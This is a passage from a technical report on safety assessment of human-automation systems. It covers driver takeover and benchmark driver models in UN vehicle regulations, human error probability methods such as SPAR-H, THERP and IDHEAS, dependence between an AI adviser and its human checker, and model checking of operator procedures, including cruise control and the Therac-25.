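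Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues tested models of this kind in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (2020). In a simulator, the car ahead braked while drivers were using either ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed, or adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a distance but had failed without warning. Drivers braked sooner when the car ahead braked harder, and later when they were relying on the adaptive system. In the model, this delay occurs because drivers who expect the system to brake don't see a shrinking gap as unusual until it has shrunk too far.

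A rival version, in which supervising the system makes people less alert and so lowers k, fitted the delays about as well, but the expectation model could predict the average delay without new parameters. Both models initially predicted slower braking than the researchers observed and had to be fitted to the data. The tests did not include a takeover request. To use such a model for Regulation 157, an analyst would have to add the alarm as a source of evidence and account for the time a driver needs to look up from a screen.

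### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

If expectation affects how drivers interpret a scene, they can look straight at a hazard without realising that they need to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues demonstrated this on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). They had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour, then put a stationary car or a rubbish bag in its path, to which the automation did not respond. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, 21 of them crashed while looking at the object. Explaining the system's limits beforehand did not prevent this.

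Those drivers had received no takeover request, which would at least have signalled that they needed to act. But with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, they would have passed the attention check in Regulation 157. The check shows that a driver is in a position to see the problem. Whether the driver understands it depends partly on the information provided at handover, and a vibrating seat gives the driver very little.

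Drivers also tend to be physically ready to take over before they are fully ready to drive. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016), in *Is Take-Over Time All That Matters?*, found that distraction barely delayed drivers in getting their hands back on the wheel, but that distracted drivers then kept to their lane less well. Measuring takeover time only until the hands reach the wheel would therefore miss much of the effect of distraction, just as measuring only a pilot's reaction time would miss that a prompt correction was too small.

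*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers driver assistance, where the driver stays in charge throughout. Regulators acknowledge in its introduction that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

### The imaginary driver

The second driver model has nothing to do with handover. Under Regulation 157, an automated system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and someone has to decide what "preventable" means. For some situations there is a formula. When a slower car cuts in, for example, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

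closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

provided that the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this comes to about 1.2 seconds.

Where the regulation has no such formula, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. Annex 3 has two mathematical models of this driver, which manufacturers and authorities may use as guidance. They cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. An analyst simulates each situation with the modelled driver controlling the car. If the modelled driver crashes, the situation counts as unpreventable. The United Nations still expects automated systems to avoid some of these crashes.

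One model gives the driver a fixed delay. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver begins to perceive a risk once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, since cars normally drift by about that much. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under two seconds, and the braking then builds up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², over 0.6 seconds.

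Because the delay is always 1.15 seconds, the other car's sideways movement by the time the model brakes is at least

0.375 m + 1.15 s × sideways speed.

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres between its side and the lane marking. If it drifts over at 0.5 m/s, it will be 15 centimetres across the marking when the modelled driver brakes. If it swerves at 1.5 m/s, it will be 1.3 metres across. The modelled driver responds no faster to the swerve than to the drift, although a human driver would probably find the swerve more alarming.

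The other model came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and uses fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly unsafe. It first checks whether the two cars' paths are likely to meet. The other car must be ahead, slower and moving closer sideways, and

sideways gap / sideways speed < (gap ahead + both cars' lengths) / closing speed + 0.1 s.

The left side is the time until the other car moves into the way, and the right side is roughly the time until the model's car has passed it. If the inequality holds, the model compares the gap ahead with two distances. For its own speed v and the other car's speed u, in metres per second, these are

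d_safe = 0.75v + v² / (2 × 4) − u² / (2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75v + v² / (2 × 6) − u² / (2 × 7).

Here 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds, 4 m/s² is comfortable braking, 6 m/s² is the model's hardest braking, 7 m/s² is the hardest braking expected from the other car, and 2 metres is the gap that should remain when both have stopped. The "proactive" risk score is

PFS = (d_safe + 2 − gap) / (d_safe − d_unsafe),

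with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A second, "critical" score (CFS) has a similar form but assumes that the other car will hold its speed, so it rises above zero only when a collision is close. While the critical score is zero, the model brakes at 4 × PFS. Once it is above zero, the model brakes at 4 + 2 × CFS.

Suppose the model's car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car 60 metres ahead is moving over at 25 m/s. The safe distance is about 92 metres and the unsafe distance about 53, which gives a proactive score of 0.87 and braking of 3.5 m/s². The fixed-delay model would not brake yet, because the time to collision is 60 / 5 = 12 seconds. It would start braking only when the gap had shrunk to 10 metres.

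The fuzzy model also has a weakness, because a car that is only wandering in its own lane could set off the path check. With these numbers, if both cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.6 metres apart sideways, any sideways speed above about 12 centimetres per second satisfies the check.

### The test against 38 near-crashes

The Joint Research Centre defends its fuzzy model by arguing that careful drivers anticipate. They ease off when a gap starts to look short and brake hard only if that isn't enough, whereas the fixed-delay model goes from no response to almost full braking. Mattas and colleagues, who developed the fuzzy model, ran both models on drone recordings of ordinary motorway traffic and found that the fuzzy model often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking. Ordinary traffic is useful for finding such false alarms, but it contains few situations in which a driver has to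 act quickly to avoid a crash.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) therefore tested both models on near-crashes. The data came from a study in which more than 3,000 American volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. The starting set was 685 events in which another vehicle cut in dangerously, only three of which were crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51 that suited a model that can only brake, excluding those in which the driver swerved or was distracted. Olleja and colleagues could reconstruct 38 of the 51 well enough to use.

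Each reconstruction removed the human driver's braking and held the car at a constant speed until a model triggered braking. The other vehicle always followed its original path. In a baseline run of all 38 events with no braking by the car, 24 ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a braking response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, relative to the human | n/a | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
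| Braked while the other vehicle was still fully in its lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it responded. All three of its crashes involved a vehicle moving sideways at relatively high speed, as one would expect from a delay that does not vary with urgency. The fuzzy model avoided every crash, but it braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and it once braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

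Olleja and colleagues conclude that one model is not competent and careful enough, and that the other is too careful. A slow model is more worrying than an overcautious one, because a system that matched it could pass the test and still crash in situations that ordinary people survive. An overcautious model can also distort the test. If it slows down at the first slight drift, it may avoid a sudden swerve a second later that no human would have been ready for, and the automated system would then have to meet a standard that no person could.

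These results call for caution. Three crashes in 24 events is a rate of 13 per cent, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 32 per cent. The test covered only cut-ins on fairly straight American roads. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed drivers in the United States, and all of them had avoided a crash. The last point matters less than it might seem, because so few of the original events were crashes.

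The effect of event selection on the comparison is harder to judge. The database mostly detected events by hard braking or swerving, so it would have missed drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently. Olleja and colleagues therefore think their drivers were average or slightly worse than average at driving safely. If so, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than these drivers did, which makes the fixed-delay model look worse and the fuzzy model somewhat better. They can't confirm this without data on the events the database missed.

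A larger test should be possible with the same database. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the European Commission reported in October 2026 that it had used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the database to study warning signs of danger. Including crashes would also show where human drivers reach their limits, which near-crashes alone cannot show.

### What "competent and careful" means in 2026

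In June 2026 a UN forum extended the standard well beyond lane keeping by adopting a general regulation on automated driving, which requires a system to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The regulation has two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, they cover cars ranging from those that may ask a driver to take over to those that never need a driver. Manufacturers must present a safety case and may not rely on a system that keeps modifying itself as it drives.

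Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect within about a month, but the countries concerned have six months to object from 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) sent out the formal notification. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes "competent and careful" as a general concept and a comparator that applies to any technology. The new rules do not tie it to a particular reaction time or equation. Manufacturers should explain how they define the driver, apply the definition and allow for differences between countries. They may use a simulated reference driver, an approach based on behaviour, or several methods together, and no method is presumed better. They have to select and interpret any data on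 real drivers appropriately. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Given the near-crash results, it makes sense to leave both Annex 3 models out of the new rules. Comparing outcomes also suits systems in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to steering. Japan has warned that it is hard to see how such systems reach their decisions, but an authority can still check whether one crashes where a careful driver would not. But manufacturers can now choose different imaginary drivers, and each authority will have to judge whether a manufacturer has picked one that is too easy to beat. Manufacturers also become responsible for validation against real drivers, which the Annex 3 models lacked when they entered the regulation.

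In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the new regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. A handover would count as complete only once the driver was physically able to reach the controls, was looking at relevant parts of the scene and had responded appropriately to the transfer. The car would give up control gradually and could take it back if the driver was not driving safely. If there was too little time for a handover, the car would have to bring itself to a safe state without attempting one.

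The proposed requirement for an appropriate response would go further than the attention check in Regulation 157. The car would judge the driver partly by how they used the controls, which is closer to evidence of understanding than the direction of their gaze. Someone would still have to define an appropriate response for each situation and test whether drivers who give one have understood what is happening.

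## How do safety assessments put a number on operator error?

In nuclear safety assessments, analysts estimate how likely a crew is to fail at a given task under given conditions. This estimate is called a human error probability, and the methods for producing it are known as human reliability analysis. US aircraft guidance, by contrast, lets analysts treat a crew's response as certain.

Analysts use the estimated probability of operator error in a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how accidents could develop in a plant and how often they would occur. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in 100 years and the crew can start a backup by hand. If crews fail to start it one time in 50, the plant loses cooling this way once in 5,000 years. If they fail one time in five, it happens once in 500 years. An error in the estimated failure rate therefore changes the calculated frequency of this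 accident by the same factor.

### A worked example with SPAR-H

Gertman, Blackman and colleagues published one of the simpler methods, SPAR-H, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2005. Analysts split a task into diagnosis, which means working out what is wrong and what to do, and action, which means doing it. The base rate of failure is 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. Analysts then rate eight conditions, and each rating has a multiplier. These are the main ones for diagnosis:

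| Condition | Multipliers that raise the error rate | Multipliers that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Barely adequate: 10 | Extra time: 0.1 |
| Stress | High: 2; extreme: 5 | None |
| Complexity | Moderate: 2; high: 5 | Obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low: 10 | High: 0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor: 5; incomplete: 20; missing: 50 | Designed for diagnosis: 0.5 |
| Displays and controls | Poor: 10; missing or misleading: 50 | Good: 0.5 |
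| Fitness for duty | Degraded: 5 | None |
| Teamwork and management | Poor: 2 | Good: 0.8 |

Ordinary conditions have a multiplier of 1. If there isn't enough time for the task, or the operator is unfit for duty, the method treats failure as certain.

Suppose a relief valve sticks open and the crew has to notice this and close a second valve behind it. Stress is high and the fault is moderately complex, but the displays are accurate. For the action, only stress matters. The calculation is

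diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04

action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

total: about 0.042, or 4 per cent.

Now suppose that the indicator wrongly shows the relief valve as closed. The diagnosis figure becomes 0.01 × 2 × 2 × 50 = 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions raise the error rate, SPAR-H therefore has a correction. If M is the product of all the multipliers, then

corrected probability = base rate × M / (base rate × (M − 1) + 1).

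With M = 200 this gives 2 / 2.99, or 67 per cent. The correction multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the result stays below 1 however large M becomes. Here, the base rate of 1 in 100 is odds of 1 to 99, which the correction raises to 200 to 99.

Because the correction applies only when there are at least three adverse conditions, adding a third can, oddly, lower the estimated probability of error. If the stuck valve were a simple fault, only stress and the misleading indicator would count, and the estimate would be 0.01 × 2 × 50 = 1, or certain failure. Making the fault harder to diagnose would add the third condition and reduce the estimate to 67 per cent.

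A bigger difficulty is deciding which multiplier should account for a problem. An analyst could argue that a false indicator makes the fault highly complex, and so raise the complexity multiplier from 2 to 5 instead of applying the multiplier for displays. The diagnosis figure would then be 0.01 × 2 × 5, or 10 per cent. Two analysts who agree completely about the valve, the indicator and the crew can therefore reach different figures, one 10 per cent and the other 67 per cent.

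### What happened when nine teams rated the same events

This disagreement occurred in a benchmark at an American nuclear plant, which Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, describe in detail. Nine teams of analysts used four kinds of method to predict how licensed crews would perform in simulated accidents. The analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers. Four crews then went through the accidents in the plant's training simulator. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report how many of them failed:

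| Task | Crews that failed | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps and start a backup pump before the seals overheat | 4 of 4 | 90% |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator after a total loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 | 70% |
| Start emergency cooling after a total loss of feedwater | 0 of 4 | 10% |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator with no other fault | 0 of 3 | 12.5% |

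The last column gives the average estimate, (failures + 0.5) / (crews + 1), under the researchers' statistical assumption. The easiest task has a slightly higher figure than the task above it only because three crews attempted it instead of four. With so few crews, the benchmark could show that a task was far harder than a team had predicted, but not whether its true error rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

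Most methods put the tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty. Teams using the same method usually produced estimates within a factor of ten of each other, which was better than many had expected after an earlier international study. However, many teams underestimated the hardest task, which every crew failed. The two SPAR-H teams' estimates were also less consistent than those from the other methods.

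Forester and colleagues traced some of the disagreement between the SPAR-H teams to single ratings. In the third task, the crew saw a misleading reading of the water flow. One team treated this as complexity, which has a maximum multiplier of 5, and the other treated it as a display problem, which has a maximum of 50. Crews often train for the accident in the easiest task, but one team rated its diagnosis as obvious (0.1) and the other as highly complex (5), a fiftyfold difference.

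Time estimates caused similar problems. In ASEP, an older method, the probability of a failed diagnosis depends mainly on how many minutes the crew has. One team allowed 23 minutes for diagnosing the need for emergency cooling and got a failure probability of 0.0133. Another allowed 36 minutes and got 0.0005, about 27 times lower, then reduced it to 0.00004 because the crews were well trained. In a different method, changing the estimated time for the hardest task from seven minutes to nine raised the probability of failure from 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

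The analysts also tended to underestimate how long crews would take. In the simple case, two teams expected crews to isolate the generator in 10 or 12 minutes, but the crews took 14 to 21. Many estimates covered the time needed to notice the signs and read through the procedure but allowed little for distractions or other work. As in the aircraft certification tests, the analysts had modelled a crew with only one problem to deal with.

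Spending more time on an analysis did not clearly produce better estimates. Two teams used the same method, one spending 250 hours and the other 90, and both were too optimistic about the two hardest tasks. Detailed study helped analysts understand how a crew might fail, but the methods gave no reliable way to convert that understanding into a probability.

### What IDHEAS changes

The NRC developed a newer family of methods, IDHEAS, partly to reduce such disagreements. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA) (NUREG-2256)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the version for everyday use. Analysts consider five functions instead of splitting a task into diagnosis and action: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. This makes them specify how the crew would fail, for example by never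 seeing the false indicator or by seeing it and believing it.

IDHEAS-ECA also combines most conditions by adding their effects. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, then

error probability = base rate × (1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …).

Multiplying weights of 2, 5 and 10, as in SPAR-H, would raise the base rate a hundredfold, but this formula raises it only fifteenfold. A doubtful rating therefore does less to magnify the effect of the others.

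The third change is to separate running out of time from making a mistake. Analysts estimate a range for the time the crew needs, compare it with the time available, and combine the two ways of failing:

total = 1 − (1 − chance of a mistake) × (1 − chance of running out of time).

Suppose a crew has a 4 per cent chance of making a mistake and needs 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If the times follow a normal distribution and 40 minutes are available, the chance of running out of time is about 2 per cent and the total chance of failure is about 6 per cent. With only 35 minutes, the total rises to 19 per cent. The result is still sensitive to the timing estimate, but a reviewer can see how much it depends on that estimate. The benchmark did not include IDHEAS-ECA, so it does not show whether analysts using the new method agree more closely.

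### When one failure makes the next likelier

Each calculation so far covers a single task, but in many safety arguments two people, or a person and a machine, must both fail before anything goes wrong. If the failures are independent, analysts can multiply the probabilities. For example, if an AI adviser gives wrong advice 1 per cent of the time and a human checker misses a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, both fail in one case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

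It is hard to justify assuming that the AI system and the person checking it fail independently. Both may rely on the same faulty sensor, and the person may have stopped checking closely because the system's advice is nearly always right.

THERP, an older method from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), has formulas for failures that are not independent. Analysts choose one of five levels of dependence by considering, for example, how close together two tasks are in time and place. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second task fails once the first has failed. In these formulas, k is the second task's chance of failing independently. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives all five formulas. The last two columns of this table apply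 them to the AI adviser and its checker.

| Dependence | Formula | Checker misses wrong advice | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 6% | 1 in 1,681 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50.5% | 1 in 198 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

These figures are only an illustration, because Swain and Guttmann designed the formulas for successive human actions. Under high dependence, the joint failure rate is about 50 times the rate under independence. If the checker's own error rate fell from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the chance of missing wrong advice would fall only from 50.5 to 50.05 per cent. Almost all the remaining protection would come from the AI system being right.

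Measurements from medicine suggest that high dependence is possible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard categories of cancer risk, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

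The THERP formulas all have the same form, so these results can be put on the same scale:

degree of dependence = (error rate after wrong advice − k) / (1 − k).

Low dependence is 5 per cent on this scale, moderate about 14 and high 50. If the error rate after correct advice is used as the unaided error rate, dependence is about 45 per cent for the most experienced radiologists and 75 for the least experienced. These estimates are probably too high, because correct advice reduces errors and the true unaided rate would be higher. Choosing among neighbouring risk categories also involves more judgement than checking whether a valve is open, so the numbers don't transfer to a control room. But they are a reason to test for independence before assuming it.

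Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence for nuclear tasks. They used records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor, because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated chance that a student who failed at the first action would also fail at the second ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, always above THERP's value for moderate dependence. But only 12 to 16 students attempted each pair, and at least one student failed at both actions in every pair listed. If five students fail at the first action, just one of them failing at the second is enough to give an estimate of 20 per cent. The results show how to measure dependence, but they are too sparse to replace the old values.

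In its newer guidance on dependence, the NRC instead has analysts first look for relationships between two tasks that could link their failures. If the tasks are neither independent nor completely dependent, analysts can make a quick estimate or study how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. For an AI adviser, they would study how wrong advice affects the checker's workload, remaining time and understanding of the plant. Studying these effects is more informative than picking one of five levels of dependence, but analysts still have to judge how large each effect is.

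### Computing the chance that a mission succeeds

Human reliability analysis gives a probability of error for each task, but an autonomous machine can change which tasks the operator faces. A drone, for example, might take a route that keeps its operator busy or one that leaves time to rest. Probabilistic model checking can handle these choices. As in ordinary model checking, a computer examines every state of a formal model, but it also calculates how likely the system is to reach a given outcome.

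The operator is a chain of states, such as "coping" and "overloaded", with a probability for each move between them. The next state depends only on the present one, so anything from the past that matters, such as hours on duty, has to be part of the state. A state can also include how much the operator trusts the machine. The drone's model contains actions as well as probabilities. When the two models run together, the best chance of success from any state is

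the largest value, over the available actions, of Σ (probability of the next state × best chance from there).

Take a drone that must photograph two targets, with an operator who has to recognise both. The numbers here are invented. An operator who is coping recognises a target 95 per cent of the time, and one who is overloaded 65 per cent. On the short route, the targets come so close together that the operator is overloaded at the second one half the time. On the long route the operator always copes, but there is a 5 per cent chance that bad weather ends the flight. The chances of success are

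short route: 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.76

long route: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.86.

The drone should take the long route. With a more skilled operator, who is overloaded 10 per cent of the time, the short route succeeds 87 per cent of the time, which makes it slightly better. The better route changes when the chance of overload is about 16 per cent. Tenfold errors were not unusual among the nuclear analysts, and an error that large in the estimated chance of overload could easily make the drone take the worse route.

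Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues applied this approach to a larger problem in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting with Human Operators* (2015). An operator remotely controlled a drone that monitored a network of roads, but the drone could also make some decisions itself. Their operator model included skill, workload and fatigue, and they used it to compute a flight plan suited to the particular operator. They could also plot how much of one goal, such as finishing quickly, the drone would have to sacrifice to achieve more of another.

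For situations where an analyst has no basis for estimating how likely the operator is to choose one road over another, Feng and colleagues treated the operator and the drone as two players in a game and calculated what the drone could achieve whatever the operator chose. The result doesn't depend on an invented probability, but it can be very pessimistic because it allows for an operator who always makes the least helpful choice. The rest of the model still needs numbers for skill, workload and fatigue. The computer's arithmetic is exact, so any error in the predicted chance of success comes from those numbers or from something the model leaves out.

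### Where the numbers come from

The main objection to all these methods is that their numbers come largely from older control rooms and expert judgement. Yang and Park note that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for THERP's degrees of dependence and recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used the same values for more than 40 years. Boring and Blackman (2007) report in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* that SPAR-H's own documents also give no clear account of where its multipliers came from, and that most of them can be traced to THERP. None of this early work involved operators who receive advice from a modern AI system.

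Practitioners reply that an uncertain number can still be useful. Most teams in the benchmark ranked the tasks correctly, and a plant needs only a ranking to decide where to improve its procedures or training. Liao and colleagues add that cautious estimates need not be a problem if analysts explain them and then study the most important ones more closely. Leaving out the probability of error, as the 737 MAX assessment did, in effect sets it to zero.

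They can also point to better data. Simulator programmes such as SACADA in the United States and HuREX in South Korea now record how crews perform. Yang and Park used student records from a third programme, which also covers 36 professional operators. Analysts have started to use the newer NRC method for digital control rooms, for example in *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*.

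This reply is convincing when the aim is to compare two designs or find the weakest step in a procedure. It is much weaker when a safety case depends on the absolute figure, such as a manufacturer's claim that an AI adviser and its checker fail together only once in 10,000 cases. Confirming that rate directly would take tens of thousands of trials.

Researchers could measure the checker's part of it with far fewer trials, by planting wrong advice and counting how often people accept it. If people accept it about half the time, 40 independent trials would put the rate between roughly 35 and 65 per cent, which would easily rule out independence. Such a test would be hard to make realistic, because people who see many errors in an afternoon will start to check more carefully. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the 40 wrong pieces would have to be spread among 4,000 pieces of advice.

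## How can a computer check an operator's procedures against a machine?

Model checking can find which operator slip, at which moment, would cause an accident, if the machine is simple enough to model. The analyst combines formal models of the procedure and the machine, and specifies what must never happen. A program then searches the combined model. If the forbidden event is possible, the search produces a counterexample, which is a list of the steps that lead to it. A human error probability doesn't identify these steps, because it only estimates how often a crew will fail at a task.

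Human factors engineers already describe procedures with task models, which break an operator's goals into activities and actions and give the conditions for each. Many task models are too loosely defined for a computer to search. *Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM)* (Bolton and Bass, 2017) describes a notation in which every part of the task has an exact mathematical meaning. Writing a procedure in EOFM can expose faults even before a computer searches it. When researchers converted the alarm instructions for a mechanical heart pump to EOFM, they noticed that the manual didn't say which end of a battery cable to disconnect.

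### Writing a procedure as a task model

Bolton (2010), in *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods*, modelled a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers. A nurse programs the size of each dose and the minimum delay between doses. The task of setting the delay looks like this:

- Set the delay (both steps, in this order)
  - Change the displayed value (one or more of these, one at a time)
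    - Change the current digit: press Up
    - Move to another digit: press Left or Right, but not both
    - Reset the value to zero: press Clear
  - Accept the value: press Enter

The button presses are actions, and everything above them is an activity. An activity can have a precondition, which must be true before it starts; a repeat condition, which must be true before the operator does it again; and a completion condition, which is true once it has achieved its purpose. For example, the nurse may start or repeat "change the displayed value" while the display differs from the prescription, and the activity is complete when the two match.

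The instructions in brackets are decomposition operators, which determine how many of an activity's steps the human operator carries out and in what order. EOFM has nine for a single human operator, and an extension adds a tenth for communication between people.

| Operator | How many steps | Order |
|---|---|---|
| ord | All | As listed |
| and_seq | All | Any order, one at a time |
| and_par | All | Any order, may overlap |
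| or_seq | One or more | Any order, one at a time |
| or_par | One or more | Any order, may overlap |
| optor_seq | Any number, including none | Any order, one at a time |
| optor_par | Any number, including none | Any order, may overlap |
| xor | Exactly one | Not applicable |
| sync | All | At the same moment |

The choice of modelling operator can affect whether the search finds a hazard. Spoilers are plates on an aircraft's wings that reduce lift. If a pilot arms them before the landing gear doors have fully opened, they can deploy too early and cause a hard landing. Bolton and Bass modelled the landing checklist with "ord" for a pilot who follows it strictly in order and "and_par" for one who takes the items in any order. With "and_par", the search found a sequence in which the pilot armed the spoilers too soon.

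At any moment each activity is in one of three execution states: Ready, Executing or Done. It can start only if its position in the task allows it. For steps that the operator takes one at a time, in any order, the rule is

start condition = (the activity above is Executing) ∧ (no other step in the group is Executing),

where ∧ means "and". If the order is fixed, the second part becomes "the previous step is Done". If the operator may choose only one step, all the others must still be Ready, and if steps may overlap, the second part disappears. There is also an end condition, which requires that none of the steps below the activity is still Executing and that enough of them are Done to satisfy the operator. The activity then changes state as follows:

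- **Ready to Executing:** the start condition and precondition are true, and the completion condition is false.
- **Ready to Done:** the start condition is true, but so is the completion condition, so there is nothing to do.
- **Executing to Executing:** the end condition and repeat condition are true, but the completion condition is false.
- **Executing to Done:** the end condition and completion condition are both true.
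- **Done to Ready:** the activity above starts again.

Suppose the prescribed delay is 20 minutes and the pump shows 00, with the cursor on the first digit. The nurse presses Up and the display changes to 10. This is still wrong, so the activity repeats. A second press changes the display to 20. The activity is now Done, and the nurse presses Enter. If the pump had shown 20 from the start, the activity would have gone directly from Ready to Done.

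### From a task model to a counterexample

A translation program turns the task model into code for a model checker, with a variable for the execution state of each activity and action. The analyst adds models of the operator's mission (such as the prescription), the interface, the machine's internal automation and the surroundings. These models share information, so a button press changes the interface, and the new display determines which of the operator's conditions are true. The task model must wait for the interface to register one action before it produces another.

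Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, work through a small example in which a car with cruise control approaches a traffic light. The car can be stopped or moving at a slow, moderate or fast speed, and its distance from the light has seven values. Halfway along, another car may merge from a side road. The driver has three tasks: keep to a desired speed, make room for merging traffic, and respond to the light. To stop at the light, the driver can brake or, from a fast speed, release the accelerator and let the car roll to a halt. The safety property is

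G ¬(car at the intersection ∧ car moving ∧ light red),

where G means "in every state" and ¬ means "not". The search found this violation:

| Position | What the driver has just done | Speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very, very far | Nothing yet, but wants a moderate speed | Slow | Green |
| Very far | Pressed the accelerator | Moderate | Green |
| Far | Turned on cruise control and released the accelerator | Moderate | Green |
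| Side road | Nothing | Moderate | Green |
| Close | Accelerated to let a merging car in behind | Fast | Yellow |
| Very close | Released the accelerator to roll to a stop | Slowing | Red |
| Intersection | Nothing, expecting the car to keep slowing | Moderate | Red |

The driver followed the procedure at every step. When the driver released the accelerator, the car slowed only to the speed set earlier on the cruise control. This is a case of mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about what the machine is doing. Bolton and colleagues added a dashboard light to show when cruise control is on, and changed the task so that the driver checks it before rolling to a stop. A new search found no violation.

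The result depends on what the modelled driver remembers and sees. This driver doesn't remember turning on cruise control, and Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that the search would not have found the problem if they had included that memory. An EOFM operator also sees everything on display at all times, so the redesign passes because the modelled driver never overlooks the new light. Real drivers can miss what is in plain view, as the test-track crashes described earlier showed. The counterexample is good evidence of a problem in the original design, but the second search is much weaker evidence that a dashboard light would fix it.

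### Generating errors automatically

Real operators don't always follow the procedure, as Au's experiment with the cockpit poster showed. An analyst could write errors into a task model by hand, but would then test only the errors they thought of.

Bolton's program generates possible operator errors. For each action in the task, it lets the modelled operator do the correct action, skip it, or do any other available action before, after or instead of it. These options include repeating a step. Doing two steps in the wrong order counts as two errors, since each action takes the other's place. The analyst sets a maximum number of errors, and the search covers every way of making up to that many. Bolton and Bass advise starting at zero and raising the maximum one error at a time. The method doesn't cover timing errors, such as doing the right action too late.

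Bolton tested this on a model of a radiation therapy machine based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays, which need about 100 times as much beam current. In X-ray mode, a spreader has to be in the beam's path to weaken it and spread it out. The safety property was that the machine must never fire at X-ray power without the spreader in place.

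With no errors allowed, the computer searched 1,648 states in under a second and found no violation. With one error allowed, it took 38 seconds to find this one:

1. The operator means to give electron treatment but presses X, for X-ray, instead of E. The machine sets the beam to X-ray power and moves the spreader into place.
2. The operator sees the wrong treatment on the screen, presses Up to go back, and presses E.
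3. The spreader moves out of the way, but the beam takes longer to change and is still at X-ray power.
4. The operator confirms the treatment. The screen shows that the beam is ready.
5. The operator presses B, and the machine fires at X-ray power with no spreader.

The operator makes one mistake and corrects it properly. When Bolton set the model checker to ignore that wrong key press, it found no other single error that led to the overdose. Bolton then changed the machine to show the beam as ready only once the power matched the selected treatment. The new design passed a search of 45,290 states with one error allowed, so an operator who presses the wrong key can now correct it safely.

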